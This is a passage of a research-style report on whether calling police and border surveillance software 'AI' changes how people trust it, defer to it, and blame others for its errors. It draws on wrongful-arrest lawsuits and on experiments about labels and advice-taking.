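# How calling a surveillance system "AI" affects trust, deference and blame

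## The question, the systems and the theories

Police forces, schools and border agencies use software to match faces, read number plates, locate gunfire and find hidden weapons. The people who sell, buy, report on and judge this software variously call it artificial intelligence (AI), an algorithm, a computer search or just "technology". The word "AI" is a label, distinct from what the system does. Psychologists, political scientists and researchers of human–computer interaction have studied whether such labels change how people respond to a machine. In surveillance, the answer matters to people who never see the software, because an officer who accepts a wrong output can stop, search or jail them.

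A lawsuit in Kentucky involves most of the decisions this report examines. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in the town of Florence. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the suit, reports that a detective ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. The software returned two men, Alain Vizcay Osorio from an old booking photo and another from a Facebook profile. The suit does not explain why the detective chose Osorio. Osorio went to jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss his suit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the ruling that the Constitution forbids an arrest based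 on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

A detective had to decide whether to rely on a match, a judge had to decide whether that reliance was lawful, and anyone who reads about the case has to decide whom to hold responsible. The judge's ruling contains the word "AI", but no court record can show whether the detective thought of the software as AI, or whether he would have checked further if his screen had called it a photo search.

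The warrant application in a Cleveland, Ohio, murder case did not use the term "AI". NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert*, a brief from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and other groups, objects that the detective never mentioned face recognition and said only that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center", an office where agencies pool intelligence. The judge who signed the warrant therefore could not consider whether to trust the software. Another judge later threw the evidence out and compared the match to a tip from an anonymous informant, according to Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case*. That comparison leads to much the same conclusion as the Kentucky ruling without invoking AI, which is a reason not to read too much into a judge's choice of term.

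### What the systems take in and put out

Face search starts with a photograph of an unknown person, which police call the probe image. The software converts the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the numbers for each face in a database of booking photos, driving licences or pictures from the web, and returns a candidate list: the most similar faces in ranked order, usually with a similarity score for each. An agency may set a threshold, a score below which the system reports no match. The output is a claim about resemblance, and the software can return a list even when the person in the probe image is not in the database at all. A poor probe image makes the list less reliable. (Border gates typically do something narrower, comparing a traveller's face with the photo in the traveller's own passport.)

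A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles. Its software finds the plate in each photograph, turns it into text and stores the text with the time and place. Officers can search the stored records later, or receive an alert when a plate on a list of wanted vehicles goes by. The records and alerts give the location of a vehicle, which may not be the location of its owner.

Gunshot detectors use microphones on roofs and poles to pick up loud bangs. The system locates a bang by comparing when it reached different microphones, and software classifies the sound as gunfire or something else, such as a firework. In some services, a person listens to the recording before an alert goes out. Police receive a time and a location, and sometimes a count of shots, but not a suspect's name.

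Some weapon scanners are gates that people walk through. Their sensors measure how objects on the body disturb an electromagnetic field, and software sorts the readings into likely weapons and ordinary things such as keys. Other products search camera footage for the shape of a gun. Both raise an alarm, often with a marked position on the body or in the picture, and a guard then has to decide whether to search somebody.

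Whether any of the four systems is AI depends on the definition. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, describe a broad definition that covers any machine performing a task people would call intelligent. All four systems meet it, and so does a simple statistical regression. Some writers reserve the term for a machine that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and none of the four is close to that. Candrian and Scherer use "AI system" for one that finds patterns in data and "algorithmic system" for one that follows rules that experts wrote.

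Even by that test, a single product can be partly AI and partly not. A gunshot detector may use learned patterns to tell a shot from a firework and plain geometry to put it on a map. Current face search programs learn from large collections of photographs, while an older license plate reader may work by fixed rules. A seller who wants to call a system "AI" and a police force that would rather not can often both defend their choice, so it is worth studying the effect of the label separately from the effect of the system.

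### Accuracy, deference, legitimacy and blame

"Trust" in a surveillance system can mean at least four things. Perceived accuracy is how often people believe the system is right. Deference is the behaviour of accepting the system's output in place of one's own judgement or further checking. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to act as it does and that people ought to obey it, so it applies to the police force more than to the software. Blame is the responsibility that people assign after something goes wrong, which they can divide among an officer, a department, a seller and the machine.

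A plate reader can be accurate even when its use is illegitimate. Koebler (2026), in *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional*, quotes an officer describing a search in Flock, a plate-reader system: "I just started running her info on Flock." One can object to that search without supposing that the camera misread anything.

People can also defer to a system without believing it. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), retell a press report about a school therapist who would be unlikely to go against an AI system's finding that a student might be suicidal, because of the potential liability. Fear of blame is enough to make the therapist defer, even if they think the finding is poor, and a questionnaire about accuracy would miss this. For the same reason, a survey in which the public rates face search as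 reliable does not show how a detective will treat a list of possible matches.

### Changing the name and changing the source

Researchers study these outcomes with two kinds of experiment that are easy to confuse. In a name comparison, participants read about the same system under different names; for example, half read about a face search by "AI" and half about the same search by "an algorithm". In a source comparison, participants receive the same advice but are told that it came from either a machine or a person. Their responses therefore reflect everything they believe about how machines and humans differ, including beliefs about motives, effort, fatigue and prejudice. A name comparison isolates the different associations of two words, provided the rest of the description stays the same. Telling the "AI" group that the system learns and the "algorithm" group that it follows fixed rules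 would change more than the name.

The result of a source comparison (human or machine) does not determine the result of a name comparison ("algorithm" or "AI"), or vice versa. Suppose people rate a human analyst's match at 60 out of 100, an algorithm's at 50 and an AI's at 65. A source comparison would show a preference for the human if the machine were called an "algorithm", but for the machine if it were called an "AI". A name comparison would show a 15-point gap between the two machines, but not whether people rate either of them higher than the analyst.

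Candrian and Scherer point to two studies of systems that screen job applicants. People preferred a human manager in the study that used the word "algorithm", but preferred the machine in the one that used "AI". Candrian and Scherer suspect that the wording caused the difference. They may be right, but separate studies differ in more than wording, and only an experiment that compares the two names directly can isolate its effect.

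Court cases fit neither design. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona judge who found no probable cause against a drink-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to formulate the arrest report. The judge's apparent drop in deference can't be confidently attributed to the "AI" label. The tool had helped produce the evidence, which a judge could reasonably worry about whatever the tool was called, and the same judge did not rule on the same report without the disclosure.

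### Following advice too much or too little

Three terms describe how people use a machine's output. Automation bias means following the output despite available evidence that it is wrong, or missing something because the machine missed it. Algorithm aversion means preferring human judgement to a machine's although the machine is at least as accurate, often after seeing the machine err. Algorithm appreciation means giving the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine than from a person.

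A Florida lawsuit describes a possible case of automation bias in which the contrary evidence came from another machine. Police arrested a man named Dillon, who lived in Fort Myers, over an incident at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant application left out the low quality of the probe image used for the face match, as well as a plate-reader query indicating that Dillon's vehicles were not in the county around the days of the incident. If that account is accurate, the police had a reason to doubt the face match and went ahead anyway. They could also have left the evidence out deliberately, which would not be automation bias.

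Aversion and appreciation concern how people judge machines compared with other people, whereas automation bias concerns how they weigh a machine's output against the other evidence. The same person can therefore show more than one. An officer might say she would rather have a colleague compare two faces, but still accept the software's candidate when no colleague is free.

Where the task is to estimate a number, experimenters measure deference with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person then moves:

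weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a participant first guesses that a crowd has 40 people. The machine's advice is 60, and the participant changes the guess to 50. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the participant ignored the advice, and 1 means the participant adopted it in full. The weight is undefined if the advice equals the first guess, because the denominator is then zero.

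Putting a high weight on the machine's estimate can be correct. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate answer gives the machine's estimate a weight of s² / (s² + a²), where s is the typical size (the standard deviation) of the person's error and a is that of the machine's. This weight is 0.5 when the two estimates are equally good and 0.8 when the machine's typical error is half the person's. In the second case, a participant who moves only halfway toward the machine's estimate gives it too little weight. Researchers therefore need to know how good the advice was before they can call deference excessive. They can rarely do this calculation for decisions about faces, because an officer either accepts a candidate or does not. Instead, they count how often people go along with the system and how often those people are right when they do.

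### Theories of what the word "AI" does

The machine heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people assume that something done by a machine is probably accurate and unbiased. *Machine heuristic* (2024) traces it to a long-standing assumption that machines perform better than people, and develops a seven-item scale to measure it from three surveys with a total of 1,129 participants. The descriptions of machines associated with the heuristic fell into six groups: expert, efficient, fair, complex and, less favorably, rigid and superfluous.

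If "AI" triggers this heuristic, people should see the system as more accurate and therefore defer to it more. But "algorithm", "software" and "automated system" also indicate that a machine did the work. Taken strictly, the heuristic predicts a difference between machine and human sources. It predicts a difference between "AI" and "algorithm" only if one word makes people think of machines more strongly, or of a better kind of machine.

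Not everyone takes the shortcut, either. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), a study of content moderation, found that users who distrust other people tend to be more positive toward machines. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, tested human and AI fact-checkers on 291 US adults and found that trust varied with how strongly the interface triggered the positive form of the heuristic. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual post from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the heuristic rated the post as more credible and accurate, but whether the source was human or AI made no significant difference across the whole sample. A difference appeared only among strong believers in the heuristic, in an analysis the researchers ran afterwards, so some people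 can react to the label even when the average effect is near zero. All three studies concern online content, and their results may not apply to surveillance, since someone who distrusts the police might well see a police force's software as part of the police.

Candrian and Scherer, reviewing earlier work, report that users expect near-perfect performance from automation and that their trust drops quickly when it errs, especially if the error comes early or on a task that humans find easy. Most people find it easy to see that two faces differ. Osorio alleges in his suit that he and the man at the bank looked very different, and such an error would look inexcusable to anyone who compared their photographs. On this theory, if the label "AI" raises expectations, it also increases disappointment when the system errs. Hidalgo (2021), in *Trusting machines versus humans. We must understand the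 difference*, gives a related reason for harsh reactions to machine errors, which is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes.

In the 1985 version of psychologist Bernard Weiner's attribution theory, people's response to a failure depends on the cause they assign to it. They hold someone responsible if that person could have controlled the cause, and they expect the failure to recur if the cause is lasting, which keeps trust low. Candrian and Scherer apply this theory to what systems are called. People think of an algorithm as a fixed set of rules that will repeat its mistake, and of AI as something complex that adapts. Candrian and Scherer therefore predicted that after an error people would trust an "AI system" more than an "algorithmic system", regain trust in it faster and be more satisfied with it. Their three studies found more favourable responses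 to the AI description.

That forgiveness could be misplaced for surveillance systems. A program trained on photographs before it was sold does not necessarily learn from a wrongful arrest in Kentucky. The seller may update it years later or never, and until then the same image can produce the same wrong candidate.

Critics accuse institutions of "math washing", or using calculation to make a contested choice look objective. They have most often made this charge against predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will happen. Ugwudike cites research in which developers and buyers portray these tools as scientifically objective, and argues that this implies the tools are racially neutral. Prospect's *The dangerous rise of policing by algorithm* quotes one seller, PredPol (later Geolitica), as saying it starts with data, or "objective, agreed-upon facts". Critics reply that police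 records reflect where police chose to look. In *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a defence lawyers' report, Sabelli, Wayne and colleagues (2021) accuse data-driven policing of "tech-washing" historic bias.

The charge also covers who gets blamed when a decision turns out badly. Ozer and colleagues draw on ethicists and legal scholars who reason that an official who follows a machine can pass blame to it, while one who wrongly overrules it has to explain why he ignored the score. On this reasoning, a cautious judge will follow the score whatever she thinks of it. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky by Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in marginal cases. The increase is evidence of deference, but Albright's explanation, that judges expected to share the blame, is an inference. Cambridge Mathematics' *Handwashing and mathwashing*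 warns that models can be used as weapons in argument and as scapegoats after a tragedy.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can absorb the blame for a failure in an automated system they had limited control over. Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her leading example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, while the design of the control room and the managers who had put off dealing with a filter that kept clogging got less attention.

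Applied to policing, Elish's concept predicts that the officer nearest the software takes the blame and the seller largely escapes it. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes a complaint alleging that an officer in Nevada "took full responsibility" for a wrongful arrest after a face match. He testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that there was none. The person nearest the software did take the blame, but Elish's concept also requires that the person lacked control. An officer who could have looked for corroboration and did not differs from the operators at Three Mile Island, who were relying on a reading from the wrong tank.

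### Where the predictions conflict

The machine heuristic and math washing both imply that people will favour a machine over a person before they have seen an error. Neither clearly implies that people will favour "AI" over an "algorithm". Math washing relies on the authority of calculation, which "algorithm" or "risk score" may convey better. Candrian and Scherer cite research in which "artificial intelligence" suggested the most complexity of ten common terms. People could take that complexity as a sign that a system is powerful or that nobody can check it. Ozer and colleagues add that AI may have no special effect, because the public tends to see human traits in it and may treat its advice like that of any other expert.

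The theories make opposite predictions about trust after an error. If the "AI" label raises expectations, trust should fall more steeply, but if it suggests a system that learns, trust should fall less and recover faster. An experiment that measures trust only once, straight after the error, cannot distinguish a small fall from a steep one that is already recovering. Both theories also assume that the user finds out about the error. A detective whose suspect has the charges dropped a year later may never connect that with the software, in which case neither theory applies well and the detective's initial belief in the system persists.

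Math washing implies that an officer who follows a wrong match is blamed less than one who erred alone, but the moral crumple zone implies no such reduction. Attribution theory would make blame depend on control, so the officer should be blamed more when the match was easier to check. Heavy blame for a careless officer is not unjust, so an experiment looking for the misplaced blame that concerned Elish would have to vary how much the officer could have done to prevent the mistake. It would also have to ask about more than the officer. A police force can gain a reputation for objectivity from its software while the detective who used it is blamed for the mistake, and a study that measures only the detective's share of the blame would miss the benefit to the force.

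## Experiments that change only what the system is called

### Ten names for one machine

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer and colleagues, 2022) tested whether "AI" sounds more capable than "algorithm" by asking people about the words. Each of 397 participants rated one of ten terms, which included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "automated system", "computer", "decision support system" and "technical system". They rated it on properties such as competence, complexity and likeness to a human, and "artificial intelligence" scored high on all three.

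The term people read explained 18% of the variance in perceived competence, and the rest was variation among people who had read the same term. If the terms made no difference, chance alone would produce roughly 2% with ten groups of about 40 people, so the words clearly do suggest different things. But "computer" scored higher on competence than "AI", which counts against the idea that "AI" makes people think of a better kind of machine.

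Langer and colleagues also asked how well the system would do at thirteen tasks compared with a human. Police and courts already use software for two of these tasks, identifying faces and predicting whether someone will reoffend. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these ratings.

People may stop paying attention to the name once they know the task. Someone judging whether a machine can identify faces may picture a phone that unlocks when its owner looks at it, whether the question says "AI" or "computer program". The study could also have missed a modest effect. With 40 people per term, a comparison of two terms has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is a large effect to expect from changing a word or two. The null result is good evidence against a large effect of the name on beliefs about face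 recognition, but weak evidence against a small one.

The second study was a vignette experiment about decisions at work. Of its 622 participants, 533 read about a machine under one of several names, and the rest read about a human manager. In some stories the decision-maker assigned work to an employee, and in others it evaluated the employee's work. Averaged over the stories, participants trusted the machine more and judged its decisions fairer when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The name had no effect on procedural justice, which is people's sense that a decision was made through a proper process. Researchers who study police legitimacy put a lot of weight on procedural justice, so this null result matters for surveillance too.

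The average advantage of "algorithm" and "statistical model" came from the stories about evaluating work. In the stories about assigning work, the order of the trust ratings reversed. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of the name depends on the task. In a made-up example, "algorithm" beats "AI" by 0.6 points when the machine evaluates people and loses by 0.1 points when it assigns jobs, so its average advantage is 0.25 points. A journalist could then report that people trust algorithms more than AI, although the average describes neither task.

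This result also casts doubt on Candrian and Scherer's suspicion that wording explains why "AI" fared better than an "algorithm" in separate studies of hiring. If they are right, "AI" should do better than "algorithm" when a machine judges people. Langer and colleagues found the opposite for evaluating an employee, the closer of the two tasks to hiring. Wording may still have mattered in the hiring studies, but it's no longer the obvious explanation.

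These associations may also be out of date. Langer and colleagues first posted their results in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT gave many people their first direct experience of something called AI. A person who hears "AI" in 2026 may think of a chatbot that writes fluent text and sometimes invents facts, and it is hard to guess how that affects the word's competence rating.

### When the system makes a mistake

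Candrian and Scherer studied what happens when a system with a good record suddenly fails. In their first study, 286 people forecast the first-year grades of real college students over twelve rounds, with a machine's forecast to help them. The researchers called the machine an "algorithmic system" for half of the participants and an "AI system" for the other half. Both groups saw identical forecasts, which were almost perfect in every round except the sixth, when the forecast missed by more than 20%. Participants learned the student's real grade at the end of each round and rated their confidence in the system from 0 to 100.

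After the error, average confidence was 67 in the AI group and 57 in the algorithm group. It then rose by about 2.4 points a round for the AI and 1.6 for the algorithm. At the end, the algorithm group rated a similar error as more likely to happen again than the AI group did, by about 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. People who thought the error likely to recur were less satisfied with the system. The two groups did not differ in how much control they thought the system had over the cause. In terms of Weiner's theory, the description changed how lasting the fault seemed but not how responsible the system seemed for it. However, participants rated recurrence and satisfaction in the same final questionnaire, so the study can't establish that expecting another error made people less satisfied.

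In the second study, 657 people forecast the prices of either stocks or cryptocurrencies, and confidence after the error was 67 for the AI and 63 for the algorithm. In the third, 561 people forecast stock prices, and the figures were 65 and 60. Both gaps are about half the size of the one in the grades study, but they are more convincing because here Candrian and Scherer controlled for how much each person had trusted the system just before the error, and the difference remained.

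Candrian and Scherer expected the gap to shrink on a harder task, since people can then blame the task. With stocks, the AI led by 66 to 59. With cryptocurrencies, which the instructions described as much less stable, it led by 68 to 65, and that difference was not statistically significant. They conclude that difficulty removes the effect, but their evidence doesn't quite support this for trust straight after the error. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another can easily arise by chance, and the test that compares the two gaps directly was not significant. The same test was significant for satisfaction, so the evidence is stronger there.

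In the third study, half the participants also read a short explanation of why the error had happened. It did not change confidence immediately, but over the following rounds it helped confidence in the "algorithmic system" recover faster. It made no difference for the "AI system". People who got no explanation were more satisfied with the "AI system" than with the "algorithmic system" (5.9 against 5.7 out of 7), while those who got one were equally satisfied with both. Explaining the error therefore raised satisfaction about as much as calling the system "AI" did.

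These experiments don't isolate the effect of the word "AI", because each group also read a short description of its system. The AI system was described as self-learning and the algorithmic system as rule-based, and the descriptions influenced what participants believed. On a seven-point scale from mechanical repetition to learning and adapting, they rated the algorithmic system about 3 and the AI system about 6.5. Someone who has just read that a system learns has a good reason to expect it to recover from a mistake, whatever it is called. Candrian and Scherer acknowledge the problem, but say they included descriptions because many people might not know what "algorithmic" means. That is a fair reason, but their experiments therefore measure the effect of believing that a system learns, which an officer whose screen says "AI-powered" may or may not believe.

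These studies also did not measure deference. They refer to "behavioral responses" but report only ratings of confidence and satisfaction. Participants in the price studies could revise their own forecasts after seeing the machine's. Those revisions would show whether the forgiving attitude toward "AI" led anyone to follow its forecasts more closely.

### From ratings to reliance

In *AI Washing*, Leffrang and Mueller (2023) tested whether selling simple statistical software as AI, the practice named in the title, influences users. They ran two online experiments that measured whether people took advice when estimating numbers. Participants had an incentive to do well, and each saw advisers under several labels, some human and some algorithmic, while the content of the advice stayed the same.

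Leffrang and Mueller found that people took more advice from human advisers when the label suggested more expertise. They found no such effect for algorithms, although participants described the algorithms differently depending on the label. Each person judged several labels, so differences between people could not blur the comparison. This makes the null result more informative than if each person had seen only one label, though the study could still have missed a small effect.

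If the same pattern held in police work, telling an officer that a trained examiner had confirmed a match would sway them more than saying that "AI", rather than "software", had found it. This is speculation from a task about numbers, but it suggests that anyone worried about inflated labels should look at the job titles of the people around a system as well as the system's name.

By contrast, a newer paper, *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Chacon, Montecino and colleagues, 2026), found that people preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot" and followed its advice more closely. This was true both for predicting stock prices, which has an objective answer, and for measuring romantic attraction, which is more a matter of opinion. In the first experiment, 115 people stated whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under various names.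 In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 568 people to a name and a task and measured how much weight they gave the advice.

So a name can change behaviour, and in this case people relied less on the machine when it had the fashionable name. But a "chatbot" is a program that holds conversations, and a sensible person might doubt that such a program is the right tool for forecasting a share price, whereas "statistical model" and "AI" can both describe the same forecasting software. The two studies are compatible if people rely less on a machine when its name suggests it was built for something else, and pay little attention to how impressive the name sounds. Neither study was designed to test that explanation, and they differ in other ways, including how many labels each person saw.

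If this explanation is right, some surveillance product names are riskier than others. A conversational assistant that searches camera footage for an officer has a name and manner that suggest general help, while the name "plate reader" describes that product's only job. Based on the evidence from Chacon and colleagues, the officer might rely less on the assistant than on the plate reader, even if both run the same search.

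### Descriptions that say more than a name

Several experiments keep the system's name the same and change what people read about it, which helps to separate the ideas that Candrian and Scherer's descriptions combined. The clearest example comes from *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports five studies with 1,167 people in total. Participants had money at stake and chose whether to use an algorithm's advice on a financial or healthcare task. Some saw a "learning" label, meant to indicate that the algorithm's predictions become more precise over time.

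People used the algorithm more when it had the label, and their use rose more steeply once its advice had improved past a certain level of accuracy. This fits Candrian and Scherer's account, in which people are more willing to stay with a system they believe learns. The effect here appeared in people's choices as well as their opinions. It also occurred even though the system was still called an "algorithm" rather than an "AI".

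Calling a system "AI" or "machine learning" makes a factual claim, and people are right to act on it if it is true. But an accurate label can still mislead. If a face search program was built with machine learning but stays fixed between updates, advertising it as "machine learning" may lead a detective to believe, wrongly, that it has learned from the wrong candidate it returned last year.

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, called the system "AI" throughout but varied what they said about its builder, design and training data. They gave 42 students, recruited from computer science courses, a practice job interview over video. Some days later, the students saw ratings of how concise and how anxious their answers had been. They believed the ratings came from an AI, but three trained people had coded the answers by hand. Half the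 students read that a graduate student had built a basic model, a decision tree trained on 150 interview transcripts. The other half read that Meta had built an advanced model, a deep neural network trained on 63 million news articles and then adjusted with interview transcripts. All the students had to pass a quiz on the description before continuing.

The students rated some of their answers before reading about the model and again while looking at its scores. Those who had read about the advanced model moved their ratings closer to the model's. They also agreed more with its written feedback and were more willing to apply it in future interviews. But their scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly from the other group's.

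The students' behaviour changed but their stated trust did not, at least not detectably with 21 people in each group, which is the reverse of what Leffrang and Mueller found. The small sample is also a reason for caution about the effects that did appear. Chu and colleagues tested six outcomes, and only two results survive the usual strict correction for running six tests, namely how closely the students' ratings agreed with the machine's and how far they moved toward them. The results for written feedback and willingness to apply it do not survive. The two surviving outcomes are the closest to deference, so the study is a useful warning that people can rely more on a system without reporting that they trust it more.

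It was also not irrational for the students to prefer the model from Meta, since a large company with a lot of data often does build the better system. The description was false, but they had no way to check it. A police force reading a sales brochure is in a similar position unless it tests the product itself, though it has more time and more reason to do so than a student looking at interview feedback.

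Critics of AI marketing often object to language that makes software sound like a person, which is a separate matter from calling it "AI". *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such language increases trust. The researchers invented sixteen products in eight pairs, including legal advisers, health apps, autonomous vehicles and drones, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used humanlike terms such as "know", "decide", "tell" or "neurons", and the other described the same functions plainly. Each participant chose between the two products in a pair, one described in humanlike terms and the other plainly. Despite the title, the experiment did not compare the term "AI" with "probabilistic automation", which is the researchers' preferred name for these systems.

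Across two studies with 954 people, when participants had to say which product they would trust for their own use, they picked the humanlike version 51% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. The result was similar when they had to say which product would give its users better output.

Drones, the product closest to surveillance, were a partial exception. In the first study, people choosing for themselves favoured whichever drone had the plain description. The same people showed no such preference when they judged which drone would work better for users in general. The preference was also absent in the second study, where the humanlike description of the drones used biological metaphors instead of words for independent action. Inie and colleagues ran 32 comparisons like this, and chance alone would make one or two of them significant. People may dislike a drone that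 "monitors" or "chooses", but this isn't much evidence for it.

Participants could not reject both products, and some wrote that they had picked the lesser of two evils. Because the choice was forced, the experiment also could not detect whether a humanlike pitch made people trust all products slightly more or slightly less. It does show that humanlike wording does not reliably win such a choice, and that the kind of product matters more.

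### Help from an AI that does not exist

In another group of experiments, people use an "AI" that does nothing. The idea comes from medical trials, where a patient may feel better after taking a sugar pill. If people expect more from themselves because they believe an AI is helping, part of the apparent benefit of any AI product may come from that belief.

*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which people unscrambled words. In the more sensitive one, 75 people did this twice. For one set of 40 puzzles, they believed an AI was watching them through their webcam, estimating their stress from heart rate and facial expressions, and adjusting the difficulty to suit. For the other set, they believed they had no help. No system adjusted the difficulty in either set.

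Before starting, participants expected to solve about 24 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. They actually solved about 24 (61%) in both cases, so on average they had underestimated how well they would do alone. Afterwards, they still rated their performance with the AI as better.

People who expected the most from the AI tended to do somewhat better with it, which Kosch and colleagues take as partial support for an effect on performance. But the correlation was modest, and because the researchers did not assign people to high or low expectations, it can't show that high expectations caused the better scores.

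Their other experiment split 255 people into three groups. One group was told about the webcam AI, one was told about a simple system that made puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and one was told it would get no help. Only the group with the simple system expected to do significantly better than the group without help. People also rated the simple system as more useful than the webcam AI. This may be because they understood the simple rule, or because they did not enjoy being watched. Actual scores were again about the same in all groups.

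Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to make people expect an AI to worsen their performance. They attached electrodes to the fingers of 64 people and asked them to identify letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. Participants believed that for half the session an AI adjusted the pace using readings from their skin. Some read that the system was reliable and had improved people's performance, while others read that it was untested and risky, and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

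Warning people that the AI would harm their performance made little difference. Across both groups, people's estimates before and after the task were about 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. Kloft and colleagues call this expectation that the AI would help an "AI performance bias".

A second experiment suggests that inattention explains part of the bias. Ninety people read only the negative description online and predicted how they would do, without performing the task. About half had to answer questions about the description correctly before they could continue. The others expected around 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it, probably because many of them had not taken in the description. Among those who had to answer the questions, the difference was about 3, which was indistinguishable from zero. They still expected to be faster with the AI, however,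 so inattention does not explain all of the bias.

Performance changed far less than expectations did. In the letter task, people were right 90.1% of the time with the sham AI and 89.4% without it, and they responded in 604 milliseconds instead of 611. Kloft and colleagues judge these differences to be real, and a statistical model of the decisions suggests that people took in information slightly faster when they thought the AI was on. But the 7-millisecond gain is less than a third of the 23 milliseconds that people gained through practice between the first half and the second. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the system. If belief in the AI caused the speed gain, one would expect it to be larger for believers than for doubters, but it was not.

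Both sets of experiments compare an AI with no help, so they can't show whether the word "AI" affected the results. A sham "computer program" might have raised expectations just as much. The experiments do show that people's sense of how much a system has helped them is poor evidence that it has. A police force that surveys its officers about a new face search tool and finds that they feel more effective has learned about their expectations. To measure their accuracy, it would need to compare their decisions with the right answers. The comprehension check also suggests that a warning on a face match may have little effect on what an officer expects from it if the officer can scroll past the warning.

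### From share prices to face matches

The experiments fall into a clearer pattern once opinions and behaviour are in separate columns.

| Experiment | What changed | Stated opinion | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Name | Different associations; no difference on thirteen tasks; "AI" less trusted for evaluating work | – |
| Candrian and Scherer | Name and description | More confidence in "AI" after an error | – |
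| Leffrang and Mueller | Name | Different perceptions of algorithms | No difference in use of algorithms' advice |
| Chacon and colleagues | Name, implying a different product | "Algorithm" preferred to "chatbot" | More use of advice from an "algorithm" |
| *Preventing algorithm aversion* | Claim that the system learns | – | More use of the "learning" algorithm |
| Chu and colleagues | Maker, model type and training data | No significant difference in trust | Ratings moved closer to the "advanced" model's |
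| Inie and colleagues | Humanlike or plain wording | No overall preference | – |
| Kosch and colleagues | Sham AI or no help | Higher expectations with AI | No difference in scores |
| Kloft and colleagues | Sham AI or no help | Higher expectations with AI, even after a warning | Very small gain |

In the experiments where people's reliance on advice changed, the wording included information about the system: that it was a chatbot, that it learned, or that a large company had trained it on a lot of data. Reliance stayed the same in Leffrang and Mueller's experiments, where the wording only made an algorithm sound more or less advanced. Two experiments are not enough to conclude that the word "AI" alone has no effect on deference. Still, differences in how people describe AI and algorithms in questionnaires do not establish that the effect exists.

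None of these tasks is much like police work. A person forecasting grades or share prices learns the right answer within moments and can adjust, and Candrian and Scherer's results on how trust recovers depend on that quick feedback. Detectives often don't get such feedback, so labels could matter more in surveillance than in the laboratory.

Experience with a system probably weakens the label's effect. Most participants were new to their system and used it for less than an hour, so the label was a large part of what they knew about it. An officer who checks license plates every day has seen the plate reader confuse letters and numbers, and probably thinks of it by its brand name. Calling it "AI" probably wouldn't change that officer's habits much. The label is more likely to have an effect in the first weeks with a new product.

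An officer may also be able only to accept or reject a candidate, in which case a small shift in confidence may change a few decisions and leave most as they were. The average weight of advice from a forecasting task doesn't show how many would change. Participants who trust a bad forecast lose part of their own bonus, but an officer who trusts a bad match can put someone else in jail.

Participants who read the workplace stories in Langer and colleagues' second study were closer to the position of a newspaper reader, a juror or a judge considering a warrant application, who never uses the software and may know little about it beyond its name. In the stories where a machine evaluated a person, participants trusted it less when it was called "AI", so a police force that hopes to impress the public with the name might get the opposite result. But the participants had no history with the employer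 in the story, whereas many people already have strong views about the police, and those views could easily matter more than the name. Collins and Jones's survey, which compares "AI" with "machine learning", is closer to policing, but answers from the public cannot show what an officer does with a match.

To settle that, researchers would have to give trained officers the same probe image and candidate list, under the heading "AI match" for half and "photo search result" for the other half. They would then count how many officers looked for further evidence before naming a suspect, and how many noticed when the right person was not on the list.

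## Experiments on following or refusing a machine's advice

Experiments that compare sources of advice show how people treat machines, but they don't isolate the effect of the word "AI". Researchers called the machine a "statistical model" in one of the best-known experiments, an "algorithm" in another and an "AI" in the newest, but none of them varied the name within an experiment. Most of these experiments do measure how people use advice, while many experiments that vary the name measure only opinions of the adviser.

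### Losing faith in a better forecaster

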